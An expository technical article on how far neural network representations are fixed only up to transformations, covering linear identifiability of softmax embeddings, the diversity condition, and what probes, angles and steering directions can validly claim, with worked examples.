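# Levels of indeterminacy in neural representations, and what each leaves interpretable

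## What it means for a representation to be fixed only up to a transformation

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector (the bias), and passes each number through a nonlinear function, the activation function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in this list is a neuron. A layer with 1,000 neurons maps every input to the network to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. This map is the layer's representation.

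Researchers also study the residual stream of transformers, the networks behind current language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the residual stream is a vector that passes through the whole network. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector's entries are also coordinates, but no activation function acts on them individually, so they are not neurons in the strict sense.

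Much research into how neural networks work is about their activation vectors. Researchers look for neurons that respond to one concept, measure angles between activations, fit small classifiers called probes, or add a vector to the activations and observe how the output changes. But the function a network computes does not determine its activations. Two networks can give identical outputs on every possible input while their activations differ by a rotation, a stretch or a more complicated transformation. A finding from any of these methods that holds for only one of the two networks cannot be a fact about their shared function.

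### Same outputs, different activations

In the simplest example, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, the network has two layers and no activation function. The first layer computes h = W₁x + b₁ from the input x, and the second computes y = W₂h + b₂. Choose any invertible matrix A of the right size and make three replacements:

W₁ → AW₁, b₁ → Ab₁, W₂ → W₂A⁻¹

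The hidden vector becomes AW₁x + Ab₁, which is Ah. The output becomes W₂A⁻¹Ah + b₂, which equals the old y because A⁻¹A cancels. This holds for every x, so comparing inputs with outputs can never distinguish the two versions. Such a change of internal coordinates, with the surrounding weights compensating, is called a reparametrization. Cain (2026) uses the physics term "gauge freedom" for it in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*.

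An activation function blocks most choices of A, since rotating a vector and then applying tanh to each entry gives a different result from applying tanh first. But real networks have many places where no activation function intervenes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through a linear map, so one can transform the stream and absorb the change into those maps. Normalization steps narrow the choice, roughly to rotations. They tested this on a transformer whose normalization treats all rotations alike, multiplying each matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The model's test loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation and rose very slightly on average afterwards, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random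 seeds.

Cain did something similar to small image classifiers, placing an invertible matrix after the last hidden layer and its inverse in the final classifier. On a dataset of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors (the cosine of the angle between them, a measure of how alike they are) changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72 between old and new lists. Cain interprets this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, which is too high. Jaccard overlap is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in the two lists combined, so 0.72 means that between eight and nine of the ten neighbours stayed. All these figures depend on which matrix the experimenter inserts,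 so they show that the geometry can change while the function stays the same, but are little guide to how much it typically would.

### Agreement between networks and recovery of factors

If activations are not unique, the next thing to know is how far from unique they are. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, define this in terms of all the parameter settings that minimize the expected training loss. A representation f is identifiable up to a class of maps H if, for any two such settings θ and θ′, some map h in H carries one representation onto the other:

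f_θ = h ∘ f_θ′

Exact equality is a lot to expect from real networks, so the definition also allows the two sides to differ by a tolerance ε. The class H has to be a group, meaning that undoing a map in H, or applying two in a row, gives another map in H. Otherwise, network 1 could count as the same as network 2 while network 2 did not count as the same as network 1. A smaller H gives a stronger result. Identifiability up to reordering determines nearly everything about a set of neurons, while identifiability up to any invertible matrix leaves the individual neurons undetermined.

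The definition just given is about agreement between trained models. Much of the older literature uses the same word for recovering the hidden factors that generated the data. For an image, these factors might include the type of object, its position and the lighting, and the hope is to recover them by training on images alone. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, write this as f ∘ g = h, where g turns the factors into an observation, f is the trained encoder and h is again a map in the permitted class. Nelson and colleagues call agreement "statistical" and recovery "structural" identifiability. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call them "relative" and "absolute".

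Encoders that recover the factors also agree with each other. If two encoders each match the factors after some map in H, then applying the first map and then the inverse of the second turns the first encoder into the second. But encoders can agree without recovering the factors. Suppose every training run on an electric circuit's sensor readings produced one coordinate equal to temperature plus current and another equal to temperature minus current. The runs would agree perfectly, but no reordering or rescaling of the coordinates would recover temperature. In *σ-PCA*, Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) consider what can remain undetermined when recovering independent sources through a linear map: scale, sign, order and rotation. They regard the first three as trivial and rotation as the worst, because it replaces each source with a mixture.

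Recovery, unlike agreement, also assumes that the world has one right list of factors. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of colour, which red, green and blue values describe as well as hue, saturation and brightness do. The problem is harder in the circuit that Joshi and colleagues use as their running example. Its temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all measurable, but resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network that keeps only temperature and current therefore loses no information, though a coordinate for voltage would still represent a real quantity. The right description depends on the task, and nobody can determine it from the activations.

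Agreement is the sense that matters most when asking what a network computes, and recovery becomes relevant when someone claims that a particular neuron or direction *is* temperature.

### How the classes of maps fit together

The possible classes of transformation only partly form a ladder from weak to strong. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use a chain of three classes. Isometries (rotations, reflections and shifts) lie inside similarities (isometries combined with one overall change of scale), which lie inside affine maps (any invertible matrix, plus a shift). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives a fuller hierarchy that also includes permutations, which lie inside the orthogonal maps.

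The classes of transformation are no longer all nested once each coordinate can have its own scale. A permutation with scaling reorders the coordinates and multiplies each by its own nonzero number. In the circuit, it can produce the code (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V), where the letters stand for the four quantities. An orthogonal map preserves all lengths and angles. Both classes lie within the general linear maps because their matrices are invertible, but neither contains the other. Doubling only one coordinate changes lengths, so it isn't orthogonal, and a 45-degree rotation mixes coordinates, so it isn't a permutation with scaling. Only the signed permutations belong to both, because a map that reorders and rescales coordinates can preserve every length only if each scale factor is 1 or −1.

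No linear map can reproduce an elementwise nonlinear one. In Joshi and colleagues' example, the code (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V), each coordinate still depends on a single quantity, but nonlinearly. Cubing one neuron's activation turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 8 and 27. No matrix acting on that neuron alone can do this, because if it sends 1 to 1, it must send 2 to 2. Conversely, no elementwise map can reproduce a 45-degree rotation. The only maps in both classes are permutations with scaling.

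| Class of maps | What it preserves | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | Each coordinate up to sign; lengths and angles | Order and signs of coordinates |
| Permutation with scaling | Each coordinate up to its own factor | Lengths and angles |
| Orthogonal | Lengths and angles | Which coordinates carry what |
| General linear | Sums, straight lines through the points, dimensions of subspaces | Coordinates, lengths and angles |
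| Elementwise nonlinear | Separation of the coordinates from each other | Sums, straight lines, lengths and angles |

A theorem that identifies a representation up to elementwise nonlinear maps is neither better nor worse than one that identifies it only up to general linear maps. The first would let a researcher label individual neurons, but adding two activation vectors would have no meaning. The second would make addition meaningful but would not support labels for individual neurons.

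### A test for claims about activations

Yao and colleagues turn this into a test. They study the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, but the test applies to any claim about activations. A claim has three parts: an object, such as a vector or a subspace, a procedure that finds the object from the activations, and a property the object is said to have. The claim must meet two conditions. First, transforming the activations and then running the procedure must give the same object as running the procedure and then transforming the result. That is, F(g·φ) = g·F(φ), where φ is the representation, g is a map in the class and F is the procedure. Second, the property must hold of the transformed object exactly when it holds of the original. An object that meets the first condition is called covariant, and a property that meets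 the second is called invariant.

A common way to look for a "truth direction" is to subtract the mean activation on false sentences from the mean activation on true ones. A linear map A sends means to means, so if the activations are transformed by A, the procedure gives Av instead of the original difference v. If v is nonzero, it stays nonzero under every invertible A. If v is perpendicular to another difference vector, rotations and uniform scaling preserve that, but a general linear map can destroy it. If the researcher instead takes the direction along which the activations vary most, a general linear map may not send the old direction to the new one, because stretching the space can change which direction has the most variation.

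A researcher could pass the test trivially by declaring that no transformations count. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest class of transformations under which it holds. They also require the class to include every transformation that the architecture allows at the site in question without changing the outputs.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, found that parallel analysis, a standard statistical method, can give different results after a change of coordinates that leaves the model's function intact. Parallel analysis estimates how many dimensions of a dataset carry real structure. It computes the variances along the data's main directions, then shuffles the values of each coordinate separately to destroy any relation between coordinates, and keeps the directions whose variance exceeds that of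 the shuffled data. A rotation leaves the original variances unchanged but alters the shuffled reference, because the shuffling works coordinate by coordinate. Karasan applied function-preserving reparameterizations to five language models and used the resulting dimension counts in a rule for deciding whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The median rate of changed decisions was 26%. Repeating the shuffle with new random seeds and no reparameterization changed none of 1,200 decisions, so randomness in the shuffling doesn't explain the changes. The rule was a case study, not a tool in use, but papers report this kind of dimension count as a property of a model.

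Two dimensions are enough to show the whole test. Suppose a hidden layer gives the activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) for three inputs. Let A be the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds the second coordinate to the first.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Input 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Input 3 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Cosine between inputs 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
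| Readout weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Scores for the three inputs | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |

Before the shear, someone could have reported that the network represents inputs 1 and 2 as orthogonal and that the first coordinate is zero on input 2. After the shear, the angle between them is 45 degrees and the first coordinate is no longer zero on input 2. Input 3 was the single nearest neighbour of input 1, at distance 1, but now inputs 2 and 3 are both at distance √2 from it. The third activation is still the sum of the other two.

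The readout is a vector of weights that turns activations into a score, here the weights of the next layer. To keep the scores the same, the readout has to change by the rule w → A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. If it had stayed at (1, 0), the scores would have been 2, 1 and 3. A displacement, a vector added to the activations, follows the rule v → Av instead, and this shear leaves the displacement (1, 0) unchanged. The same pair of numbers therefore transforms differently depending on whether it is a readout or a displacement, so a probe's weights are not automatically a direction in which to push the activations.

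### The objection from the single trained network

A deployed model has one set of weights and one set of coordinates, so an engineer who measures a right angle between two of its activations has measured something real. Why should it matter that an equivalent set of weights, which nobody has, would give 45 degrees?

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry is a fact about the trained network. That is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring one frozen model, where a team can use any quirk of the coordinates that proves useful. But the team can't yet present the right angle as part of what the network computes. Until someone shows that the angle stays stable across seeds and runs, it is a fact about these weights and the training run that produced them. Yao and colleagues say that researchers rarely test for this stability.

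Contrary to the objection, the coordinates of a deployed model are also not always fixed. Karasan cites two compression methods, QuaRot and SpinQuant, that insert rotations into the residual stream and fold them into the neighbouring weights. Before the weights are rounded, the rotated model computes the same function as the original. A statement about individual residual-stream coordinates could therefore be true of the model as trained but false of the rotated copy.

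One can measure stability, and it can differ from one property to another. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, by finding the best map from one copy's representation to the other's and recording the remaining error as a fraction of the representation's diameter. Reordering the coordinates left an error of 0.22. Allowing rotations lowered it to 0.15, and allowing any linear map lowered it to 0.13. The drop was certain because a larger class of maps can only lower the error, but its size suggests that the second run reproduced a fair part of the first run's geometry in different coordinates.

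## Freedom up to any invertible linear map

In the two-layer network without an activation function, any invertible matrix could transform the hidden activations without changing the outputs. The same is true at the end of language models and image classifiers, where a matrix turns the final hidden vector into a score for each possible output. Under a condition that most language models probably meet, the final hidden vectors of two models with identical outputs can differ only by an invertible linear map.

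### From equal probabilities to a matrix

The models in question produce probabilities in two steps. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) with d entries, the embedding. In a transformer, this is the vector just before the last linear layer. Each possible output y, such as a token or a class label, has its own learned vector g(y) of the same length, the unembedding. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the output's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

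p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_z exp(f(x)·g(z))

The sum runs over all possible outputs z. For two outputs a and b the denominator is the same, so it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms leaves the log-odds:

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

Suppose a second model, with embedding f′ and unembedding g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The left-hand side is then equal in the two models, so the right-hand sides must be equal too:

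f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b))

Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. Choose d pairs, and make the differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a square matrix L and the differences g′(a) − g′(b) the columns of L′. Together the d equations are Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x) = Af(x)

The matrix A does not depend on x, so the same A works for every input. The argument also doesn't depend on how the two networks compute their embeddings, so the networks could have different depths or architectures.

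In a small example, the unembeddings and log-odds together determine each embedding. Three tokens have unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one input has the embedding (2, 1). The log-odds of the second and third tokens against the first are then 2 and 1. A second model has unembeddings (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). To give the same log-odds, its embedding (u, v) must satisfy u − v = 2 and v = 1, so it must be (3, 1). The same calculation applies to every other input, so the second model's embeddings are the first model's after the shear used in the earlier example.

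Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), building on earlier work on recovering hidden sources from data. The theorem covers ordinary classifiers, the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, and several methods that learn from unlabelled images. It doesn't cover the word-embedding method Word2Vec, which applies a further nonlinearity to the score. If the last layer has a bias, one can append a 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y), and the freedom then includes a shift as well as a matrix.

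Roeder and colleagues also state that a single matrix relates the unembeddings of the two models, which is slightly too strong. Adding the same vector to every unembedding raises all the logits by the same amount and changes no probability. With d = 1, unembeddings of 0, 1 and 2 could become 1, 2 and 3, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1. What the probabilities determine is the differences between unembeddings. If the embeddings span all d dimensions, these follow the readout rule, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*:

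g′(a) − g′(b) = A⁻ᵀ(g(a) − g(b))

### The diversity condition

The derivation needs d pairs of outputs whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 possible outputs, and language models easily have enough. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and an embedding with 768 entries. Roeder and colleagues add that, with enough outputs, randomly initialized weights violate the condition with probability zero. A trained model could still come close to violating it, and then some directions of the embedding would have almost no effect on the probabilities.

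Image classifiers often fail the condition. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has a final hidden vector of 2,048 entries, and its usual ImageNet version has 1,000 classes. The class vectors have at most 999 linearly independent differences, so at least 1,049 dimensions of the hidden space do not affect the predicted probabilities.

Having enough outputs is not sufficient either. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two-dimensional embeddings and three tokens, whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All three unembeddings have the same first entry, so the first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to every logit. One can add a cosine wave to that coordinate, or replace it with any other function of the input, without changing any probability, but in general no matrix relates the old embeddings to the new ones.

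Such a component may still matter if something other than the last layer uses the embedding. Some recent language models feed a hidden vector back into the network in place of a token, to continue a computation without producing text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that a model whose token predictions are optimal can still have arbitrary content in the directions that the unembedding maps to zero. Good next-token scores therefore don't guarantee that the fed-back vectors will work well as inputs.

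### How close trained networks come

Real training runs don't end with identical probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close to linear the relation between trained networks' representations is. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a linear combination of each network's activations, chosen so that the two correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible matrix relates the two representations, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

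Their most controlled test was a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional embedding. One network generated the labels, so new networks with the same architecture could fit them perfectly. Two such networks learned to predict the labels, starting from different random weights. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned their embeddings with small errors.

For a harder case, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the network had to pick the matching bottom patch from among patches of other images. The embedding always had 64 dimensions. Linear similarity between separately trained networks rose during training, with more training data, and as the researchers widened the hidden layers in steps from 64 to 8,192 units. One would expect these increases from the theorem, since larger networks with more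 data should come closer to the best possible fit, though the theorem gives no rate.

Finally, they compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were much more linearly correlated across the models than three earlier layers were. Because CCA can find spurious correlations in noisy dimensions, they first kept only the 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions with the most variance in each model. However, an invertible matrix can change which directions have the most variance, so two models with an exact linear relation could keep different directions and score below 1.

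The GPT-2 comparison also falls outside the theorem as Roeder and colleagues proved it, because the four models have embeddings of different lengths, and no invertible matrix can map a vector of 768 entries to one of 1,600.

### Without the diversity condition

Marconato and colleagues characterize models that assign the same probabilities, without assuming diversity or equal width. They start from the subspace spanned by the embeddings and the subspace spanned by the unembedding differences. A component of an embedding that is perpendicular to every unembedding difference has no effect on the log-odds, and neither does a component of an unembedding difference that is perpendicular to every embedding.

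Suppose that embeddings vary only in the first two of three coordinates, and unembedding differences only in the first and third. Then only the first coordinate affects any probability. In general, projecting each subspace onto the other gives the parts that affect the probabilities. The two parts always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity.

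They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate the parts of their embeddings and unembeddings that affect those probabilities, with the unembedding map compensating for the embedding map. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. Because the probabilities determine effective complexity, a model with 1,600 dimensions that gave exactly the same probabilities as one with 768 could use at most 768 of its dimensions to predict the next token.

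### Properties that all or none of the equivalent models have

Researchers have often found that pairs of words with the same grammatical relation have parallel differences. In many models g("easiest") − g("easy") is parallel to g("luckiest") − g("lucky"). The formula for log-odds gives this a meaning in terms of probabilities. If the first difference is β times the second, then after any text s,

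log [p("easiest" | s) / p("easy" | s)] = β · log [p("luckiest" | s) / p("lucky" | s)]

With β = 1, any text that makes "luckiest" ten times as likely as "lucky" also makes "easiest" ten times as likely as "easy". With β = 2, it makes "easiest" a hundred times as likely. Marconato and colleagues also prove the converse: if the log-odds are proportional after every text, the differences are parallel within the part of unembedding space that matters. The probabilities alone determine whether this kind of parallelism holds, so every model with the same probabilities must have it. The proof doesn't depend on what the words mean and would work equally well for four random strings.

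Two unembedding differences count as parallel if they are parallel in the part of the space that affects outputs, however they differ elsewhere. In the three-coordinate example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) count as parallel because the third coordinate never affects an output.

Similar reasoning applies to questions about a text. Take the text s = "All roads lead to Rome" and the query q = "What is the written language?". Given s followed by q, a good model predicts "English". The model has relational linearity for q if some matrix Q and vector r satisfy

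f(s, q) = Qf(s) + r

for every text s, where f(s, q) is the embedding after both strings. The information needed for the answer is then linearly available from the text's embedding before the question appears. Marconato and colleagues require this only within a chosen subspace, such as the one for the names of languages.

Now let a second model have f′ = Af. Its embedding after the query is

f′(s, q) = A(Qf(s) + r) = (AQA⁻¹)f′(s) + Ar

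This has the same form, with AQA⁻¹ in place of Q, so the second model has the property too. Since A is invertible, the argument also works in reverse, so either all the equivalent models have relational linearity for this query or none do. Without diversity, the conclusion still holds if the property involves only the parts of the two spaces that affect the model's predictions. The same guarantee applies to a linear probe that predicts the answer from the text's embedding.

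The theorem does not settle whether it is all or none for a given query. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested this on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They prompted each model with a sentence and a question about the sentence's tense, truthfulness, language or subjectivity, then trained a linear classifier to predict the model's answer from its activations for the sentence alone. They measured agreement by the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

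At the middle layers, agreement for tense and truthfulness was 0.90 or higher in both models. For language it was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. Llama judged subjectivity slightly worse than a rule that always gives the most common label, yet the classifier reproduced Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. The activations therefore contained the model's own answer in linear form, whether or not it was correct. The gap between Llama and Gemma does not contradict the theorem, because the two models have different probabilities. Valer and colleagues also put the query before the sentence, and the theorem does not cover the middle layers.

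Plots of the directions with the most variance in language models often show parallel differences in the full space, although equal probabilities alone don't guarantee them. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions in the irrelevant dimensions would dominate such plots, so the distortions must be small. Perhaps the diversity condition holds at the widths developers choose, or perhaps training favours some of the equivalent models over others.

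### Which claims survive

When diversity holds, a claim about final-layer embeddings is a claim about the model's probabilities only if multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix A leaves it true. If the embeddings of a hundred French sentences span 12 dimensions in one model, they span 12 in every equivalent model. If one embedding is a weighted sum of others, the same weights work in all of them. Parallel differences between embeddings stay parallel and keep the same ratio of lengths, because A stretches both by the same factor.

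Invertible linear maps also preserve intersections of subspaces. If the subspaces for tense and language share a line, their images under A share the image of that line, and if they share only the origin, so do their images. A researcher can therefore report that two concepts occupy subspaces that share only the origin, but the probabilities don't support the stronger claim that the subspaces are orthogonal.

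An invertible linear map can send any nonzero direction to the first coordinate axis, so it need not preserve individual coordinates. It can also change lengths, angles, cosine similarity and the ranking of directions by variance.

Some quantities that look geometric are the same in every equivalent model because they combine an embedding with an unembedding. For example, adding a displacement v to an embedding changes the log-odds of a against b by v·(g(a) − g(b)). The transformation rules for displacements and readouts cancel in this product.

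Where the diversity condition fails, all these guarantees cover only the part of the embedding that affects the outputs. Two ResNet-50 networks with identical output probabilities could differ even in the number of dimensions their final activations span.

### The last layer and exact equality

The derivation depends on the embedding entering the log-odds linearly, which is true only at the last hidden layer, because earlier layers pass through further nonlinear computation. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers by assuming that the rest of the network hardly distorts distances. If it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and the outputs are themselves identifiable, then two trained networks agree at the earlier layer up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). These transformations are a narrower class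 than the general linear maps, but the error grows quickly with L, and the square root reaches 0.46 at L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test on real networks.

The other restriction is that the probabilities must be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. Two models also cannot be relied on to become equal by both reaching the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues note that models of this form cannot fit that distribution perfectly, because a softmax gives every token some probability, while some sequences never occur in real text.

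### Recovering the true factors up to a linear map

Two models' representations can match up to an invertible matrix even if neither recovers the factors that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) gives conditions under which an ordinary classifier recovers them. The hidden factors of each example must form a unit vector z. Within each class, z must follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, around that class's own centre. There must be enough classes, with centres spread out in enough directions. Different factor values must produce different data, and training must reach the global minimum of the loss. Under these conditions, the classifier's embedding is a linear function of z.

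The earlier derivation helps explain why. Under this distribution, and with equally common classes, the true log-odds of class a against class b are κz·(v_a − v_b), where v_a and v_b are the class centres and κ measures how tightly examples cluster. The true class probabilities then follow a softmax model with the true factors as its embedding. A classifier that matches these probabilities must have an embedding that agrees with the true factors up to a matrix, just as it would agree with another classifier's embedding. The linearity therefore comes from the assumptions, and the result is only as believable as the claim that real factors affect log-odds in this way.

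In simulations that met the assumptions, with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned embedding explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors and much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10). Those settings also met the distributional assumptions, so the lower figures presumably come from limited data and imperfect training. Replacing the assumed distribution with a normal one made almost no difference (99.6%), but a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, lowered the figure to 85.4%.

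Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in image datasets with known factors. On Shapes 3D, a set of rendered scenes, linear predictions of object size correlated with the true values at 0.21 when made from the pixels and at 0.99 when made from a convolutional network's embedding. On photographs of a robot arm, the correlation for one position coordinate rose only from 0.44 to 0.71. Even a correlation of 0.99 does not establish that the whole embedding is linear in the factors, as the theorem requires, because an embedding with 512 dimensions can make a few factors linearly readable while also containing many nonlinear functions of them.

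Recovery up to a linear map would also not show what a single coordinate represents. The circuit code that mixed temperature with current in both coordinates would still count as a complete success.

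## What a linear probe shows when coordinates are arbitrary

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation vector h, with the weights w and the constant b fitted to labelled examples. Suppose a probe tells true sentences from false ones with 95% accuracy. A researcher could report that some linear function of the activations separates true from false, that this probe is right 95% of the time, or that w is the direction in which the network represents truth. The first claim still holds after an invertible linear change of coordinates, and so does the second if the probe is trained with some care. But the weights change, so any claim about the concept's direction changes too.

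### Scores stay while weights change

If the activations change from h to Ah + t, the weights A⁻ᵀw give the score

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah + t) = w·h + (A⁻ᵀw)·t

The last term is the same for every input, so the probe can absorb it into its constant. A linear probe can therefore produce any scores after the change of coordinates that it could produce before. A training procedure that uses only scores and labels, such as least squares without a penalty, has the same best scores in both coordinate systems.

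The relations between weight vectors are less stable. Suppose the readouts for two concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After the shear used earlier, which adds the second coordinate to the first, the same scores require the weights (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the angle between them changes from 90 to 135 degrees. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) infers relations between moral concepts from the geometry of separately trained probes' weights. That geometry depends on the network's coordinates, as angles between activations do.

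### Why a readout does not determine a displacement

When coordinates change by an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av and a readout w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so copying a readout's numbers into a displacement gives a result that depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts readouts to displacements consistently across all coordinates is the one that always returns zero.

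In two dimensions, take w = (1, 0) and a matrix A with rows (1, 0) and (c, d), where d is not zero. A doesn't change the first coordinate, so the readout is still (1, 0) and the rule must return the same displacement (p, q) as before. But the displacement law turns (p, q) into (p, cp + dq). These are equal only if p = 0 when c = 1 and d = 1, and only if q = 0 when c = 0 and d = 2.

An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, lets us treat a probe's readout weights as a displacement. If the change of coordinates A is orthogonal, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so weights and displacements transform the same way and the weights can be copied directly. If A is an orthogonal map multiplied by two, the displacement doubles in length while the readout halves. They still point the same way, so their directions can be compared, but the weights now have the wrong length as a displacement, which matters when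 they are added to activations to steer a model.

The data can also be used to turn w into a displacement. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Under A it becomes AΣAᵀ, so Σw becomes AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = AΣw, which is the displacement law. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule uses the data as well as w. The vector Σw, called the activation pattern, gives each coordinate's covariance with the score. It usually points in a different direction from w, but the angle between them depends on the coordinates, and the two vectors are equal after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that turns Σ into the identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed a model's answers with directions built from the means of two classes of activations. They chose the means over probe weights because a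 classifier's weights also cancel noise and may not point along the difference between the classes.

A linear probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the vector that stores the feature it detects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a layer that stores "cat" and "happy" by adding one vector for each. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (10, 1) for happy. For its output not to depend on happy, a cat probe must be perpendicular to (10, 1), and to score 1 on the cat vector it must be (1, −10). This probe detects cat perfectly, even though it is at an angle of 84 degrees to the cat vector.

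Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements can store many features at once, and that limits on the vectors' lengths rule out the extreme cases. In the example, the probe has to be about ten times as long as the cat vector. Reading the features requires each probe to give a score near 1 for its own feature and near 0 for the others. Each score is a readout applied to a displacement, so it stays the same under every invertible map.

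They also prove that features stored as a weighted sum need not be linearly readable. If at most k of m features are active at a time, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k). Reading them all linearly takes at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons.

Different ways of fitting a probe can also give different weights. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, compares the difference in class means, a covariance-corrected version of that difference, and logistic regression. All three separated the classes cleanly, but in distinct directions. A hyperplane has only one normal direction, so the paper's description of these as three normals to the same separating hyperplane can't be literally true. The difference in means follows the displacement law and the covariance-corrected version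 follows the readout law, so there is no reason to expect the two to match.

### When the activations leave the weights open

Even in fixed coordinates, the data may not determine w. Suppose every activation in a dataset is a multiple of (2, 1). The readouts (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.2) all give (2, 1) a score of 1, so they agree on the whole dataset. On a new activation (0, 1) they give 0, 1 and 0.2. In general, adding to w any vector perpendicular to all the training activations leaves every training score unchanged. With 500 examples from a layer of 4,096 neurons, at least 3,596 dimensions of w are undetermined.

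Accuracy on new inputs is then undetermined as well. Logistic regression has a related problem whenever a probe can separate the training classes perfectly, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Something other than the data must determine the weights, usually a regularization penalty.

### How penalties tie a probe to its coordinates

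Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and target scores 1 and 0.4. We fit three probes without a constant. The first minimizes the sum of squared errors alone, the second adds the squared-norm penalty w₁² + w₂², and the third instead adds the sparsity penalty |w₁| + |w₂|. The table gives the fitted scores for the two inputs, with each probe retrained after each change of coordinates.

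| Penalty | Original coordinates | Rotated by 45 degrees | Second coordinate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 |
| Squared norm | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.36 |
| Sparsity | 0.5, 0 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.23 |

If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, a linear probe gives the same scores when its weights change from w to A⁻ᵀw. These two weight vectors have the same length for every w exactly when A is orthogonal, so rotations leave a squared-norm penalty unchanged. Tripling a coordinate changes the penalty because a third of the original weight now makes the same contribution to the score, and the penalty therefore shrinks that contribution less.

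With a sparsity penalty, even rotating the coordinates can change the probe's predictions. The fitted weights are (0.5, 0) in the original coordinates and (0, 0.49) in the rotated ones. Both have a single nonzero entry, but the rotated axis is an equal mixture of the original two, so the probe can no longer distinguish the two inputs. Only signed permutations preserve the sum of absolute values for all weights. If a sparse probe needs just five neurons, that number therefore depends partly on the choice of axes.

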